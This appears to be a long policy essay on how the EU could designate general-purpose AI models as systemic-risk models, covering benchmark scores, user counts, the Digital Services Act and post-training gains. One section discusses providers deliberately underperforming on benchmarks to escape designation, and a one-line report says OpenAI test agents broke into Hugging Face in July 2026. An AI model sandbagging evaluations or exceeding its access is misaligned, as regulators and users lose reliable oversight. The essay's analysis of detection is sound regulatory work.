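The published figures are not enough to complete step three. The proposed set of benchmarks also includes small parts of SWE-bench Verified, which has models fix real software bugs, and MLE-bench, which has them do machine-learning engineering. Both test whether a model can act as an agent, using tools to work through a long task, but the worked example leaves them out. DeepSeek-V3 passes on the four benchmarks the example does use.

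### Stable rankings and uncertain borderlines

Hobbhahn and colleagues used Kendall's tau to measure how much the ranking changes when the data change. Kendall's tau compares the order of every pair of models in two rankings. It is 1 if all the pairs are in the same order, 0 if half are reversed, and −1 if all are reversed.

| Change to the data | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Random noise of 2.5 percentage points (standard deviation) | 0.97 |
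| Random noise of 5 points | 0.91 |
| Random noise of 10 points | 0.72 or 0.82 (the study prints both) |
| One benchmark removed | 0.91 to 0.93 |
| Two benchmarks removed | 0.80 to 0.88 |
| 20 of the 33 models removed, average of 100 trials | 0.98 |
| 30 of the 33 models removed, average of 100 trials | 0.81 |

With 33 models there are 528 pairs, so a tau of 0.97 means only nine pairs changed order. The researchers call their analysis preliminary but conclude that the method is robust enough for practical purposes. That conclusion seems fair for the overall ranking.

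A regulator has to decide which side of a threshold a model is on, and models near the threshold can move across it even when the overall ranking is stable. Mistral Large missed GPT-4o's score by 0.05, a gap that four more correct answers on GPQA-Diamond would have closed. Even the smallest amount of noise in the robustness test typically moves a model's score by about 0.13, more than twice that gap. The Commission would need a margin of error around the reference score, or additional evidence for models within that margin, and the study proposes neither.

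The data also contain some odd results. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, is listed at 73.3% on MATH-level-5, slightly above o1-preview, one of the best reasoning models of late 2024. Llama's score is almost certainly an error or one of the few missing entries that the researchers estimated. They describe the exercise as a proof of concept and say a real implementation would have to be much more rigorous.

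### When the test set-up fails

The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored −2.66, third from last and more than four points below DeepSeek-V3, the weaker model it builds on. Hobbhahn and colleagues explain that R1 kept running out of tokens before answering. A reasoning model writes out long chains of working first, and the test cut them off. The low score resulted from poor elicitation, meaning that the prompting, tools and settings did not bring out what the model could do.

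Poor elicitation alone would therefore have cleared R1, one of the most capable models of early 2025. The three-step test would have cleared it at the first step, since it scored 49.9% on MMLU-Pro. Stopping early saves money, but it means later results can't expose a mistake. QwQ-32B-Preview, another reasoning model, scored under 3% on three of the four benchmarks and 80.5% on HumanEval. Anyone who saw all four results would suspect a fault, but a tester who stopped after MMLU-Pro would have only the 2.7% score from that benchmark.

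Some of these faults are easy to detect. Random guessing would score about 10% on MMLU-Pro and about 25% on GPQA-Diamond, which has four options per question. QwQ scored below chance on both, and R1 scored far below chance on GPQA-Diamond. A rule requiring a retest after any below-chance result would have caught both models. The proposed test procedure specifies other settings in detail. Models must explain their reasoning, receive no worked examples and run at a fixed level of randomness, and most benchmarks require an average of three runs. However, the procedure does not set a minimum length for answers, and answer length was the problem with R1.

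Less obvious differences in set-up also affect scores. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), a leaderboard run by a company that tests models, lists two versions of GPT-4o at 50% and 54%, compared with 43.9% in the JRC study. Using either of those results in the formula would raise the reference score by 0.2 to 0.3, enough to put Qwen2.5-72B below the threshold if its own result stayed the same. DeepSeek-V3, by contrast, scored within a percentage point of its JRC result. A change in set-up can therefore help one model more than another, so scores are comparable only if the same tester runs every model, including the reference, under the same conditions.

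### Deliberate underperformance

A provider below the compute threshold would benefit from a low score. Hobbhahn and colleagues say it might get one by making the model weaker on the benchmarks or by testing it in a way that does not bring out its full ability. Their main reply is that developers publish results on the same benchmarks to attract customers, so a low score would damage the model's reputation. Hobbhahn and colleagues would also prohibit training on the test questions, whether to raise or lower the score, and rely on statistical analysis and whistleblowers to detect violations. If the regulator gets a substantially better score with the methods the provider says it used, the regulator's score would replace the provider's.

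The argument from reputation works best for a model far above the threshold, because it would have to look much worse to fall below it. Customers would hardly notice if a borderline model lost one or two points. A provider might also advertise results from a favourable set-up and report lower ones from the official set-up, although the discrepancy would give the AI Office a good reason to run the tests itself. Testing by the AI Office is probably the most effective safeguard, because the four question-based benchmarks are cheap to run and the Office can test any publicly available model without the provider's help. Hobbhahn and colleagues accept that agent benchmarks are more vulnerable, because results depend heavily on the tools and instructions the model is given.

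The study's chosen benchmarks are public. Providers need the questions to test their own models, but published questions also end up in training data, which can raise scores without improving ability. The study therefore suggests that the regulator could keep hidden questions as a check.

### Benchmark saturation in 2026

A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score so well that their scores no longer distinguish them. By 2026, most of the proposed benchmarks were saturated or nearly so. In February 2025, Hobbhahn and colleagues described GPQA-Diamond as clearly unsaturated. On 1 September 2026, its top three models scored 95.45%, 95.20% and 94.70%, according to Vals AI, which has stopped running it on new models. *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns from Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks* reported that the testing company Artificial Analysis had dropped MMLU-Pro, on which the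 leading model scored 90.1%. On the other two benchmarks, MATH-level-5 and HumanEval, OpenAI's o3-mini had already scored 95.2% and 97.0% in the JRC study's own data.

Whether GPQA-Diamond counts as saturated depends on the definition. The JRC study requires the three most capable models to be within one percentage point of the maximum, so it would still pass at 95%. But benchmarks often contain faulty questions, and no model can be expected to reach 99% on such a test. The study does let the regulator lower the maximum to allow for this. A definition based on whether the scores can be told apart avoids the problem. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, use an index of this kind:

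S = exp(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

The index, S, is close to 1 when the gap between the best and fifth-best models is small compared with the uncertainty in their scores. On GPQA-Diamond the gap was 1.5 points (95.45% − 93.94%). Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of questions as the sample size, so that very large benchmarks don't dominate their analysis. This gives a standard error of about 8.4 points. The ratio of the gap to that error, R, is then 0.18, and S is 0.97, well above the 0.9 threshold for their "very high" band. With all 198 questions as the sample size, S would be a moderate 0.64, but the gap would still be too small to separate the five models statistically.

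Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 language benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29 of them. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated. Keeping the questions private made no clear difference, but only four of the 60 were private, so this evidence is thin. They also describe problems besides saturation with SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI no longer uses. OpenAI found that some of the benchmark's tests rejected correct solutions, and that results increasingly reflected whether a model had seen the relevant software during training.

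*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of problems in model evaluation, points out that a saturated benchmark may still work as a coarse filter even when it is unreliable for ranking the leading models. A low score can show that a model is well behind the frontier, provided the test set-up works. But the cut-off has to rise as models improve. Of the 138 models on Vals AI's list, 131 score above the study's 40% cut-off for GPQA-Diamond, so it would now exclude hardly any. A 90% cut-off would leave 26 models, several of them small and cheap, and the benchmark could not reliably rank them. The Commission would need harder benchmarks to decide which of those models match the most advanced.

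Hobbhahn and colleagues recommended replacing saturated benchmarks every six months, with advice from a group of experts. But new benchmarks require new weights and a new score for the reference model, so a model near the threshold could change category because of which questions were chosen.

Old benchmarks may also yield information beyond their scores. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), by researchers at LASR Labs, the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere, examined how models reached their answers as well as whether the answers were right. The researchers took questions that the three best earlier models had all answered correctly, and collected newer models' correct solutions to them. Another language model compared the solutions in pairs, and the researchers used its judgements to predict how the newer models would do on harder questions. For 16 models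 released in late 2025 and early 2026, the prediction error was about a fifth of the error from using the saturated scores alone.

The method has two weaknesses that matter for designation. It underestimated the first reasoning models in early 2025, so it might have failed on mostly the same models as the JRC score. It also lost much of its accuracy in coding, cybersecurity and science without the model's written reasoning, which many providers do not show to users. The Commission could request that reasoning in an investigation, but an outside researcher could not.

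### A line that moves with the frontier

Because the Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, the reference model for the score must change as the frontier advances. Hobbhahn and colleagues would update the threshold every six months, placing it between the weakest model that still counts as "most advanced" and the strongest that does not. They used GPT-4o for February 2025, but by July they thought o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would be more realistic.

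If the threshold had risen to o1-preview's score of 2.79, only two of the 33 models would have remained above it. DeepSeek-V3, at 1.83, would have lost its systemic-risk status within months of its release. The model would have been just as able to help someone write malicious software, and just as many copies would have been in circulation, but its provider would no longer have had to assess those risks or report serious incidents unless the model also qualified on other grounds.

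It is reasonable to raise the threshold as models improve. The newest capabilities are the least understood, and defences against older models have had time to develop. Without regular updates, the category would also eventually include nearly every model on the market. These are reasons to supervise new models most closely, but it doesn't follow that a dangerous capability becomes acceptable once better models exist. Duties meant to prevent a specific harm would be better based on a fixed level of ability, such as being able to give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon. The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities does not set such a level.

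If the Commission used both this score and the fixed compute presumption, an old model above 10^25 FLOP would keep its systemic-risk status by default, while a more capable and more efficient model could lose that status at the next update.

### General ability and specific dangers

None of the four benchmarks measures danger directly. A model's knowledge of graduate chemistry is relevant to making a chemical weapon, but so is its tendency to comply with harmful requests, and a model may have either without the other. Joaquin Vanschoren, one of the three researchers behind the capability score, addresses this problem in a separate JRC study, *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (2025). He argues that high capability does not necessarily mean high risk, and that a model behind the frontier can still be dangerous. He proposes adding safety benchmarks, which test for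 particular harmful abilities and tendencies.

His procedure has two tiers. All general-purpose models would take the inexpensive capability tests, along with quick checks for manipulation and for signs that people could lose control of the model. Models above a minimum level of capability would then take more demanding tests on risks such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Models intended for sensitive uses such as medical diagnosis would also take these tests, whatever their general ability. Human experts would also try to provoke harmful behaviour, since a fixed set of questions cannot cover everything.

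The first tier could still miss a model that is weak in general but unusually good at one dangerous task. The exception for sensitive uses helps only if the intended use is known, and someone planning an attack will not declare it. If the first tier included a short test for each major type of risk, it would miss fewer of these models, but it would cost somewhat more to run.

Safety benchmarks are also less developed than capability benchmarks. Vanschoren considers those for cybersecurity fairly mature, but those for manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage. His examples for manipulation include OpenAI's MakeMePay, which tests whether one AI model can persuade another to send it money, a very different task from influencing voters. For loss of control, he cites a measure of how long a task a model can complete on its own. A survey he cites lists 144 safety datasets, but many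 cover only a narrow topic, and many use questions written by AI models, which can be unreliable. On AILuminate, a broader benchmark covering 12 types of hazard, many models gave unsafe responses more than 10% of the time. Such failures may reflect weak safeguards more than unusual ability, so a high failure rate cannot by itself show that a model matches the most advanced ones.

Vanschoren calls his proposal a "dual-trigger" framework but does not make entirely clear whether a model would need to fail on both grounds or only one. Requiring both would fit Hacker and colleagues' argument that high-impact capabilities are necessary but not sufficient for systemic risk. Allowing classification on safety results alone would catch more of the dangerous models, but it would be hard to reconcile with Article 3(65), which limits systemic risk to risks specific to high-impact capabilities. Under the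 present Act, safety benchmarks are therefore most useful as additional evidence about models whose general ability is already close to the frontier.

### Legal certainty

Microsoft's German subsidiary, Microsoft Deutschland, argued in *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act* that relying fully on benchmarks would not provide legal certainty, because they saturate quickly, are often replaced and have no standard method. The German parliament's lobbying register, in its entry *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025), records that the company sent the paper to the economy ministry on 23 June 2025.

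Microsoft called capability evaluations the best measure in principle and wanted them as an optional alternative to compute. It also asked for the compute threshold to rise to 10^26 FLOP. An optional test would suit providers, which could choose it when it gave the better result, but it would do little to catch models below the threshold. Not everyone in the industry regards compute as the more certain measure. BSA (2025), a trade group for software companies, complained that the rigid compute threshold in the Commission's draft guidelines itself created legal uncertainty.

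The AI Office took a view close to Microsoft's on the related question of which models are general-purpose. Its draft guidelines described benchmarks as "too immature" to provide reliable criteria, according to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines*. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* reported that the final version kept compute as the best available measure, despite calling it an "imperfect proxy".

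The objection is strongest against a benchmark score that applies automatically, because a provider can't plan for the two-week notification deadline if the questions and the reference model change every six months. It is weaker against designation, because no extra duties begin until the Commission has decided on the individual model. A published score would give providers below the compute threshold some more certainty. The Commission could reduce the remaining uncertainty by announcing each new reference model in advance and running the tests itself before it relies on a result.

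## Number of users as a ground for designation

The last two criteria in Annex XIII concern the number of users a model has, which capability scores don't measure. Under (f), a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU's internal market once it has 10,000 registered business users. Criterion (g) covers registered end-users but sets no number. The presumption in (f) is only of market impact, not of systemic risk, so the Commission still has to weigh the other criteria before designating the model. It is an open legal question whether market impact alone could support designation.

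The presumption means the Commission doesn't need to carry out an economic study, but it does little to identify the most important models. The EU has more than 30 million businesses, so a model needs only about one in 3,000 of them to reach the threshold of 10,000, and a sole trader counts as much as a bank. Customers who registered but never used the model seem to count too. The Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on dominant online platforms, also uses the figure of 10,000, but it counts only business users who were active during the year. Most successful commercial models probably pass the AI Act's threshold easily. For end-users, the Commission has to decide case by case what number is high enough to matter.

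### How a popular model can do harm

In a study for the Joint Research Centre, Röttger and colleagues propose a way to measure reach, starting from the influence of chat assistants on what people read and believe. A slight bias hardly matters in one conversation, but its effect grows with the number of users. If a model's slant changes the mind of one user in a thousand on some political question, it moves ten people when the model has 10,000 users and 45,000 people when it has 45 million, all in the same direction. The effects of ten models with different slants and 4.5 million users each would partly cancel out, which is a reason to consider the reach of individual models as well as the overall use of AI.

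The study's hypothetical examples include models that argue against AI regulation whenever the subject comes up, fall back on gender stereotypes in creative writing, treat American customs as the norm, or give wrong information about climate change. None of these models has to be near the frontier. However, the study does not estimate how much a biased model shifts opinion.

Röttger and colleagues concede that reach alone does not plausibly cause catastrophes, so its risks are probably less severe than those of frontier capabilities. However, they consider the risks of reach much more certain. Experts disagree about how likely a model is to help someone build a biological weapon, whereas biased models already have many millions of users. The harm from biased models also comes from ordinary use, without anyone intending it.

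The study leaves out two other ways AI can affect society. One is the effect of AI as a whole, for example on jobs, which no single model causes. The other is the use of a model in a critical setting such as a hospital or a power grid, where a fault may be dangerous even if the model has only a few dozen users. Hacker and colleagues warn that a compute threshold may overlook small systems embedded in critical infrastructure. A user threshold would overlook them too.

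### Counting users

Röttger and colleagues define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model by giving it an input to which it responds. This includes people who type questions into a chatbot and programmers whose software calls the model, but not people who read an article written by AI or whose email passes through an AI spam filter. If indirect exposure were included, every internet user would count towards the reach of every major model, and the measure would be useless.

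The definition excludes some people whom a model strongly affects. Hacker and colleagues describe how errors in one leading model could spread through hiring and lending. A rejected applicant may never have used the model. Criterion (f) partly makes up for this because the employer or bank counts as a business user, but each counts only once, however many applicants it assesses.

For each general-purpose model, every company that gives people access to it would report three monthly figures for the EU:

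- the number of registered users who sent more than N requests through a user interface, such as a website or an app;
- the number of internet addresses that sent more than N requests through an interface without registration, a rougher measure because one person may use several addresses;
- the number of users who sent more than N requests through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software call the model.

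The study does not set a value for N. N should be more than one, to leave out people who try a model once, but low enough to include casual users. For APIs, Röttger and colleagues prefer counting users to counting requests or access keys, because one customer may send millions of requests or hold many keys, and a key is not tied to a particular model.

The regulator would then add up each model's users across all the companies. Companies with few users would be exempt from reporting. Röttger and colleagues expect reporting to start at thousands of users, which they think would include hundreds of companies. They expect a model's reach to become relevant to systemic risk when it has millions of users. Because nobody knows how users are distributed across models, they suggest collecting reports for several months before setting either threshold.

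The study calls all of these companies "providers", but many would not be providers under the AI Act. A cloud company that offers Meta's Llama models to its customers is a host, and the provider is Meta. Röttger and colleagues leave open whether the Act allows such reporting. Article 91 lets the Commission demand information from a model's provider, but this helps little if only the hosts know how many people use the model. Requiring hosts to report monthly would probably need new legislation.

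### An example with three hosts

Suppose three companies serve the same open-weight model in the EU. Company A runs a chat website. Company B sells access through an API to 4,000 customers: 1,000 programmers who use the model themselves, 2,999 makers of small apps, and company C. Company C built a popular app on B's service. The small apps have 300,000 users between them, and each app is below the reporting threshold. Everyone in the example sends more than N requests a month.

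| Company | Users it reports | People who use the model through it |
|---|---|---|
| A (chat website) | 1,200,000 | 1,200,000 |
| B (API) | 4,000 | 301,000, not counting C's users |
| C (app built on B's API) | 900,000 | 900,000, of whom 150,000 also use A |
| Total | 2,104,000 | 2,251,000 different people |

The reports double-count the 150,000 people who use both A and C. They also count 3,000 API accounts that belong to app makers, including C, whose users already appear in its own report. But they omit the 300,000 people who use the small apps. These errors partly cancel, leaving the total about 7% too low.

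If the threshold were two million users, these errors would not affect whether the model reached it. But if 450,000 people used both A and C, the true number would be 1,951,000, and the reported total would wrongly put the model over the threshold. Röttger and colleagues expect double counting to be negligible, which seems optimistic for popular apps. Still, an error of this size is tolerable when the number of users is only one factor in an overall assessment.

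A missing report would be more serious. If C did not report, the total would drop to 1,204,000, little more than half the true number, because B counts C as a single customer. API figures alone can therefore make a very popular model appear to have few users, so the method depends on reports from the companies that build apps as well as from those that run the model.

### Downloads and surveys

Röttger and colleagues reject public figures as a measure of how many people use a model, although such figures would be simpler to use. These include web searches, press coverage, mentions on social media and downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models. Download counts are a poor guide to the number of users, because one download may serve a million people or none. The figures also cannot be limited to the EU or show when people stop using a model. Closed models have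 no downloads, and publicity on social media is easy to manufacture.

The regulator could survey users instead of relying on companies, but most people know only the name of the product they use. The AI Act applies to models, and a survey could estimate how many Europeans use ChatGPT but not how many use a particular version of GPT-4o. The regulator would also have to repeatedly survey a large sample in every member state, since the numbers change from month to month.

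These are good reasons not to base a threshold on download counts or survey results. The Commission could still use both to decide which models to investigate. A sudden rise in downloads of an open-weight model, for instance, would justify asking the largest hosts for their figures.

When users are counted by model, the count can change abruptly. If a company changes the model behind its chatbot, the new model can gain millions of users in a day and the old one can lose them. Röttger and colleagues propose reassessing reach regularly, for example every month. A designated provider, however, must wait six months before asking for a reassessment, and by then its model may have hardly any users left.

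### Whether the duties fit

The main practical objection to designating a model for its popularity is that the resulting duties were written for other dangers. For example, protecting a model against theft makes sense if a thief would gain something unavailable elsewhere, but it achieves little when anyone can download an equally good model, and nothing when the model itself is open-weight.

The Code of Practice, which sets out how providers can meet their duties, has the same emphasis. Röttger and colleagues examined its third draft, from March 2025, and found that its four main types of risk all came from frontier capabilities. The drafters had deliberately narrowed the list. Discrimination and harm to democratic processes appeared only as further risks to consider. The final Code, published in July 2025, also prioritises four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;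 loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Manipulation is the closest to the concern about reach, but it more clearly covers strategic attempts to distort people's beliefs than an unintended slant.

Designating popular models would also impose costs on more companies and draw the AI Office's attention away from frontier models. The Office's staff would need expertise in social bias as well as security. Röttger and colleagues add that some governments see bias as political, so the policy could make the Act more contentious.

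They reply that most of the duties are general enough to cover bias. For example, a provider has to report on its model's risks and what it has done about them, and the report can include tests for political or racial bias as well as tests for dangerous capabilities. The draft Code also listed discriminatory tendencies as a possible source of risk, and the number of users as a factor that could increase it.

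The reply works well for evaluation and for risk assessment and mitigation, the most substantial duties in Article 55. It works less well for reporting serious incidents, because a gradual change in public opinion doesn't produce an incident to report, and it doesn't work for protection against theft. A popular but ordinary model would therefore be subject to some useful supervision and some pointless obligations. Röttger and colleagues do not decide whether the supervision justifies those obligations.

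### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms and search engines, already includes duties designed for widely used services. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* reports 28 such services after the latest designations in August 2026.

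| | AI Act, criteria (f) and (g) | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| What the Commission designates | A model | A platform or search engine |
| Threshold | 10,000 registered business users; none for end-users | 45 million average monthly active users |
| Published user counts | Not required | Required at least every six months |
| Effect of reaching the threshold | Presumed market impact, one of seven criteria | Designation |
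| End of designation | Reassessment, on request after at least six months | After a full year below the threshold |

Designated services must assess and reduce the risks they create, including risks to fundamental rights, elections, public health and children. They must also undergo annual independent audits and give vetted researchers access to their data, according to Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*. Audits and data access suit slow, cumulative harms, which may be detectable only across thousands of conversations. The AI Act does not give outside researchers a comparable right to data about a general-purpose model. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, puts the maximum fine for breaking the DSA's rules at 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

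Hacker and colleagues argue that the DSA identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does, because it does not tie the concept to the most advanced models. They are right about risks that grow with the number of users, but the DSA's approach would work poorly for a model that could help a handful of people make a weapon.

### Zalando's challenge to its user count

The German fashion retailer Zalando sells its own stock on its website and lets other sellers offer theirs through its Partner Programme. Only the Partner Programme makes it an online platform under the DSA. In April 2023 the Commission designated Zalando on the basis of more than 83 million monthly users. Zalando replied that only about 30 million should count. It based that figure on the value of the Partner Programme's sales, in effect assigning a little over a third of its users to the programme.

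The General Court of the European Union rejected Zalando's challenge to its designation on 3 September 2025. According to the court's *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal against the designation* (2025), the relevant users were all those exposed to information from outside sellers, whether or not they bought anything. Zalando could not separate them from its other users. When Zalando and an outside seller offered the same item, both used one product page, and customers learned who the seller was only after choosing, for example, a size. The Commission could therefore treat all 83 million users as exposed.

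Zalando also complained that the law was too uncertain, because the Commission had never adopted a method for counting users. The law firm A&L Goodbody's *Zalando v Commission* (2025) explains that the Court accepted that companies have some freedom to choose their own method, but required it to be reliable and not to underestimate the number. The Court did not consider this freedom a breach of legal certainty. It also found the number of users a suitable basis for the rules, since a large marketplace can expose a significant part of the EU's population to dangerous or illegal products.

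Zalando told Euronews (2025) that the lack of a common method leads to uneven application of the law. It appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, on 13 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Zalando filed appeal before Court of Justice of the European Union*. MLex's *Zalando appeal of platform classification published in EU Official Journal* (2026) lists six grounds of appeal, including claims that the General Court wrongly presumed users' exposure and reversed the burden of proof. Peers notes that the appeal was still pending in October 2026. Amazon lost a similar case and has also appealed.

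On 14 October 2026, the General Court rejected another challenge, brought by Technius, the company behind the pornography site Stripchat. The issues again included legal certainty and equal treatment (InfoEUROPA, *Sentencia TGUE. Asunto T-134/24. Technius LTD/Comisión*, 2026). Technius had continued the case even after the Commission withdrew Stripchat's designation.

If the Zalando judgment survives the appeal, it will help the Commission defend a numerical threshold for end-users under criterion (g), even one without a detailed counting method. It is less certain that the Commission could count all of a company's customers as users of one model when the company can't tell which of them use it. The DSA counts people exposed to information and obliges companies to publish the number, whereas Annex XIII counts registered users and the AI Act doesn't oblige companies to publish how many they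 have. A court might therefore expect the Commission to do more of the counting itself.

### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. As of early December 2026, the extra duties have not taken effect. They apply four months after notification, by January 2027, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

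The number of users had passed the threshold long before. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU* reported that ChatGPT's search function had 11.2 million average monthly users in the EU in October 2024 and 41.3 million in the six months to March 2025. Euronews (2025) reported 120.4 million for the six months to September 2025, and OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page gives 185.6 million for the six months to September 2026.

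The designation came about ten months after the first figure above 45 million was published, even though OpenAI supplied the figure and the threshold was clear. In that time, OpenAI changed the models behind ChatGPT more than once. This matters little under the DSA, because the designation applies to the service whichever model it runs on. Under the AI Act, a procedure that long could end by designating a model that most people had stopped using.

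The figures cover only people who use ChatGPT to search the web, and it is unclear how far the designation extends to the rest of the product. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, cites a Politico report that most conversations may remain outside the designation. A request for the names of candidates in a local election would probably fall under the DSA, while a discussion of whom to vote for might not. Such a discussion is closer to the kind of influence that worries Röttger and colleagues.

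The DSA requires a company to assess risks from its service and from "related systems". Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, argue that ChatGPT's chat function could be one such system. Even if it is not, they expect the assessment to consider how the underlying model was designed and trained, since this affects how ChatGPT selects and ranks sources. Mast (2026), in *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf*, considers the classification defensible but expects its effects to depend on how the Commission applies it.

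The label also depends on how a company offers its model. In Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*, a Commission source says that ChatGPT resembles a search engine because it can direct people to websites, and that the conclusion would have been different for a chatbot built into a social network, such as Grok. A chatbot that neither searches the web nor belongs to a designated platform may fit neither category, however many people use it.

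The two laws overlap where a model is part of a designated service. Under Recital 118 of the AI Act, a service that complies with the DSA is presumed to meet the corresponding duties in the AI Act, unless the model creates significant systemic risks that the DSA does not cover. Designation under the AI Act would therefore add little for an outdated model used mainly through one very large search engine or platform. It would add more for an open-weight model that reaches 50 million Europeans through a thousand small apps, because each app would fall far below the DSA's threshold and the model's developer would not know the total number of users.

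## Models that gain abilities after pre-training: reasoning, tools and modification

Pre-training usually takes most of a model's training compute, but a model can become far more capable afterwards. Its provider can train it to reason step by step and let it use more computation on each answer. A developer can connect it to tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. Another company can download an open-weight model and train it further. These changes can require very little training compute compared with the 10^25 threshold, and connecting a tool requires none. To designate a model that has improved in these ways, the Commission has to rely mainly on criterion (e) of Annex XIII, which covers capability.

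### Reasoning training and longer answers

Reasoning models learn largely through reinforcement learning. The model writes many attempts at a problem, a program checks the answers, and training adjusts the parameters to make successful reasoning more likely. The trained model writes out its reasoning at length before it answers. Each token takes about two operations per parameter, so writing 20,000 tokens of reasoning before a 500-token answer takes about 40 times as much compute as writing the answer alone.

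A result from 2025 shows how little compute the extra training can take. Researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on 1,000 solutions written by a Google model. This is a form of distillation, in which one model learns from another's output. Training took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or roughly 10^19 FLOP, about three millionths of the compute used to train the original model. The new model, s1-32B, solved 50% of the 30 problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition called AIME, up from 27% for the original. When the researchers made it work for longer, it solved 57%. OpenAI's o1-preview solved 45%.

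In November 2025 the Chinese social media company Weibo released VibeThinker-1.5B, which it built on another small Alibaba model. Weibo put the cost of the additional training at $7,800. The model's score on the same competition rose from 6.7% to 80.3%, just above the 79.8% of DeepSeek-R1, which has over 400 times as many parameters.

Both models improved mainly in areas where a program can check the answer. On the graduate-level science questions of GPQA-Diamond, s1-32B was well behind o1-preview, and VibeThinker was about 25 points behind R1. The two models' results show that a model's compute is a poor guide to how good it is at a particular skill, but they don't show that a low-cost model can match frontier models in general.

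### What counts as training compute

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), providers should generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities towards the 10^25 threshold, with some exceptions. The table applies the guidelines to what happens after pre-training.

| Activity | Does it count? |
|---|---|
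| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that update the parameters | Yes |
| Generating private training data, including data the provider discards | Yes |
| Training other models whose parameters the provider merges into this one | Yes |
| Generating training data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training a larger model that this one learns from by distillation | No |
| Training a separate model to score answers during reinforcement learning | No |
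| Safety tests, and experiments that only teach the developers something | No |
| Answering users' questions | No |
| Adding prompts, tools or other software | No |

The guidelines do not list the last two activities, but neither involves training the model.

Counting the compute used to generate discarded data greatly increases the total for reasoning models. In the Commission's example, a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. If the model has N parameters and each sample is L tokens long, generating the samples takes 100 × 2NL = 200NL operations. Training on the chosen ten takes 10 × 6NL = 60NL. The total is 260NL, more than four times the figure for training alone.

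Even so, a developer can do a lot of reasoning training without crossing the threshold. The training that turned DeepSeek-V3 into R1 took about 0.8 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek could have used eight times as much compute for that stage and stayed below 10^25 FLOP.

The Commission expects providers to keep counting a model's training compute after release. It treats everything a provider does to a model from the start of pre-training as part of a single lifecycle, so V3 and R1 would be two stages of the same model. If the Commission had designated V3, the extra duties would presumably have extended to R1 without a second decision. A practical advantage of designation is that a provider can't escape it by renaming an improved version. But counting compute after release fits awkwardly with Recital 111, which refers only to activities before deployment.

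### What criterion (e) adds

Four parts of criterion (e), adaptability, scalability, autonomy and access to tools, can each cover a kind of improvement that training compute misses.

Adaptability could mean how much a model improves with a few examples or a little extra training. Qwen2.5-32B would rate highly on this measure, since 1,000 examples nearly doubled its score in the mathematics competition. The Commission could in principle collect this evidence about the original model before anyone else modified it.

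Scalability could mean how much a model's results improve when it has more computation for each answer, or when many copies work together. A tester would then need to run the model with several limits and report all the results. The difference between s1-32B's scores of 50% and 57% is only two problems, so a serious test would need many more questions.

Autonomy and tools are closely connected, because a model without tools can only produce output for someone else to act on. The European Commission says in its answers to common questions about the Act that the autonomy or tool use of the models behind AI agents "can be decisive" in designation. It uses "agent" to mean something that takes in information from its environment and acts in ways that may affect that environment. A model with unremarkable scores on ordinary question-and-answer tests could therefore still be designated if it works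 unusually well on its own. The Commission calls its thinking about agents preliminary and does not suggest how much autonomy is enough.

The risk became real in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later investigated the incident.

### METR's time horizon

METR also publishes the best-known measure related to autonomy. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the testers first pay professionals to do the tasks and record how long the successful attempts take. They then run the AI agent six times on each task and fit a curve to its successes and failures. The curve has roughly this form:

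p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the time horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. If k is 1, an agent with a horizon of 20 hours has an 80% chance on a five-hour task and a 20% chance on an 80-hour one.

The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can run unattended, and agents usually finish a task several times faster than people do. A two-hour horizon also does not mean that an agent has an even chance on every two-hour task. A GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about two hours always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks of similar length, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

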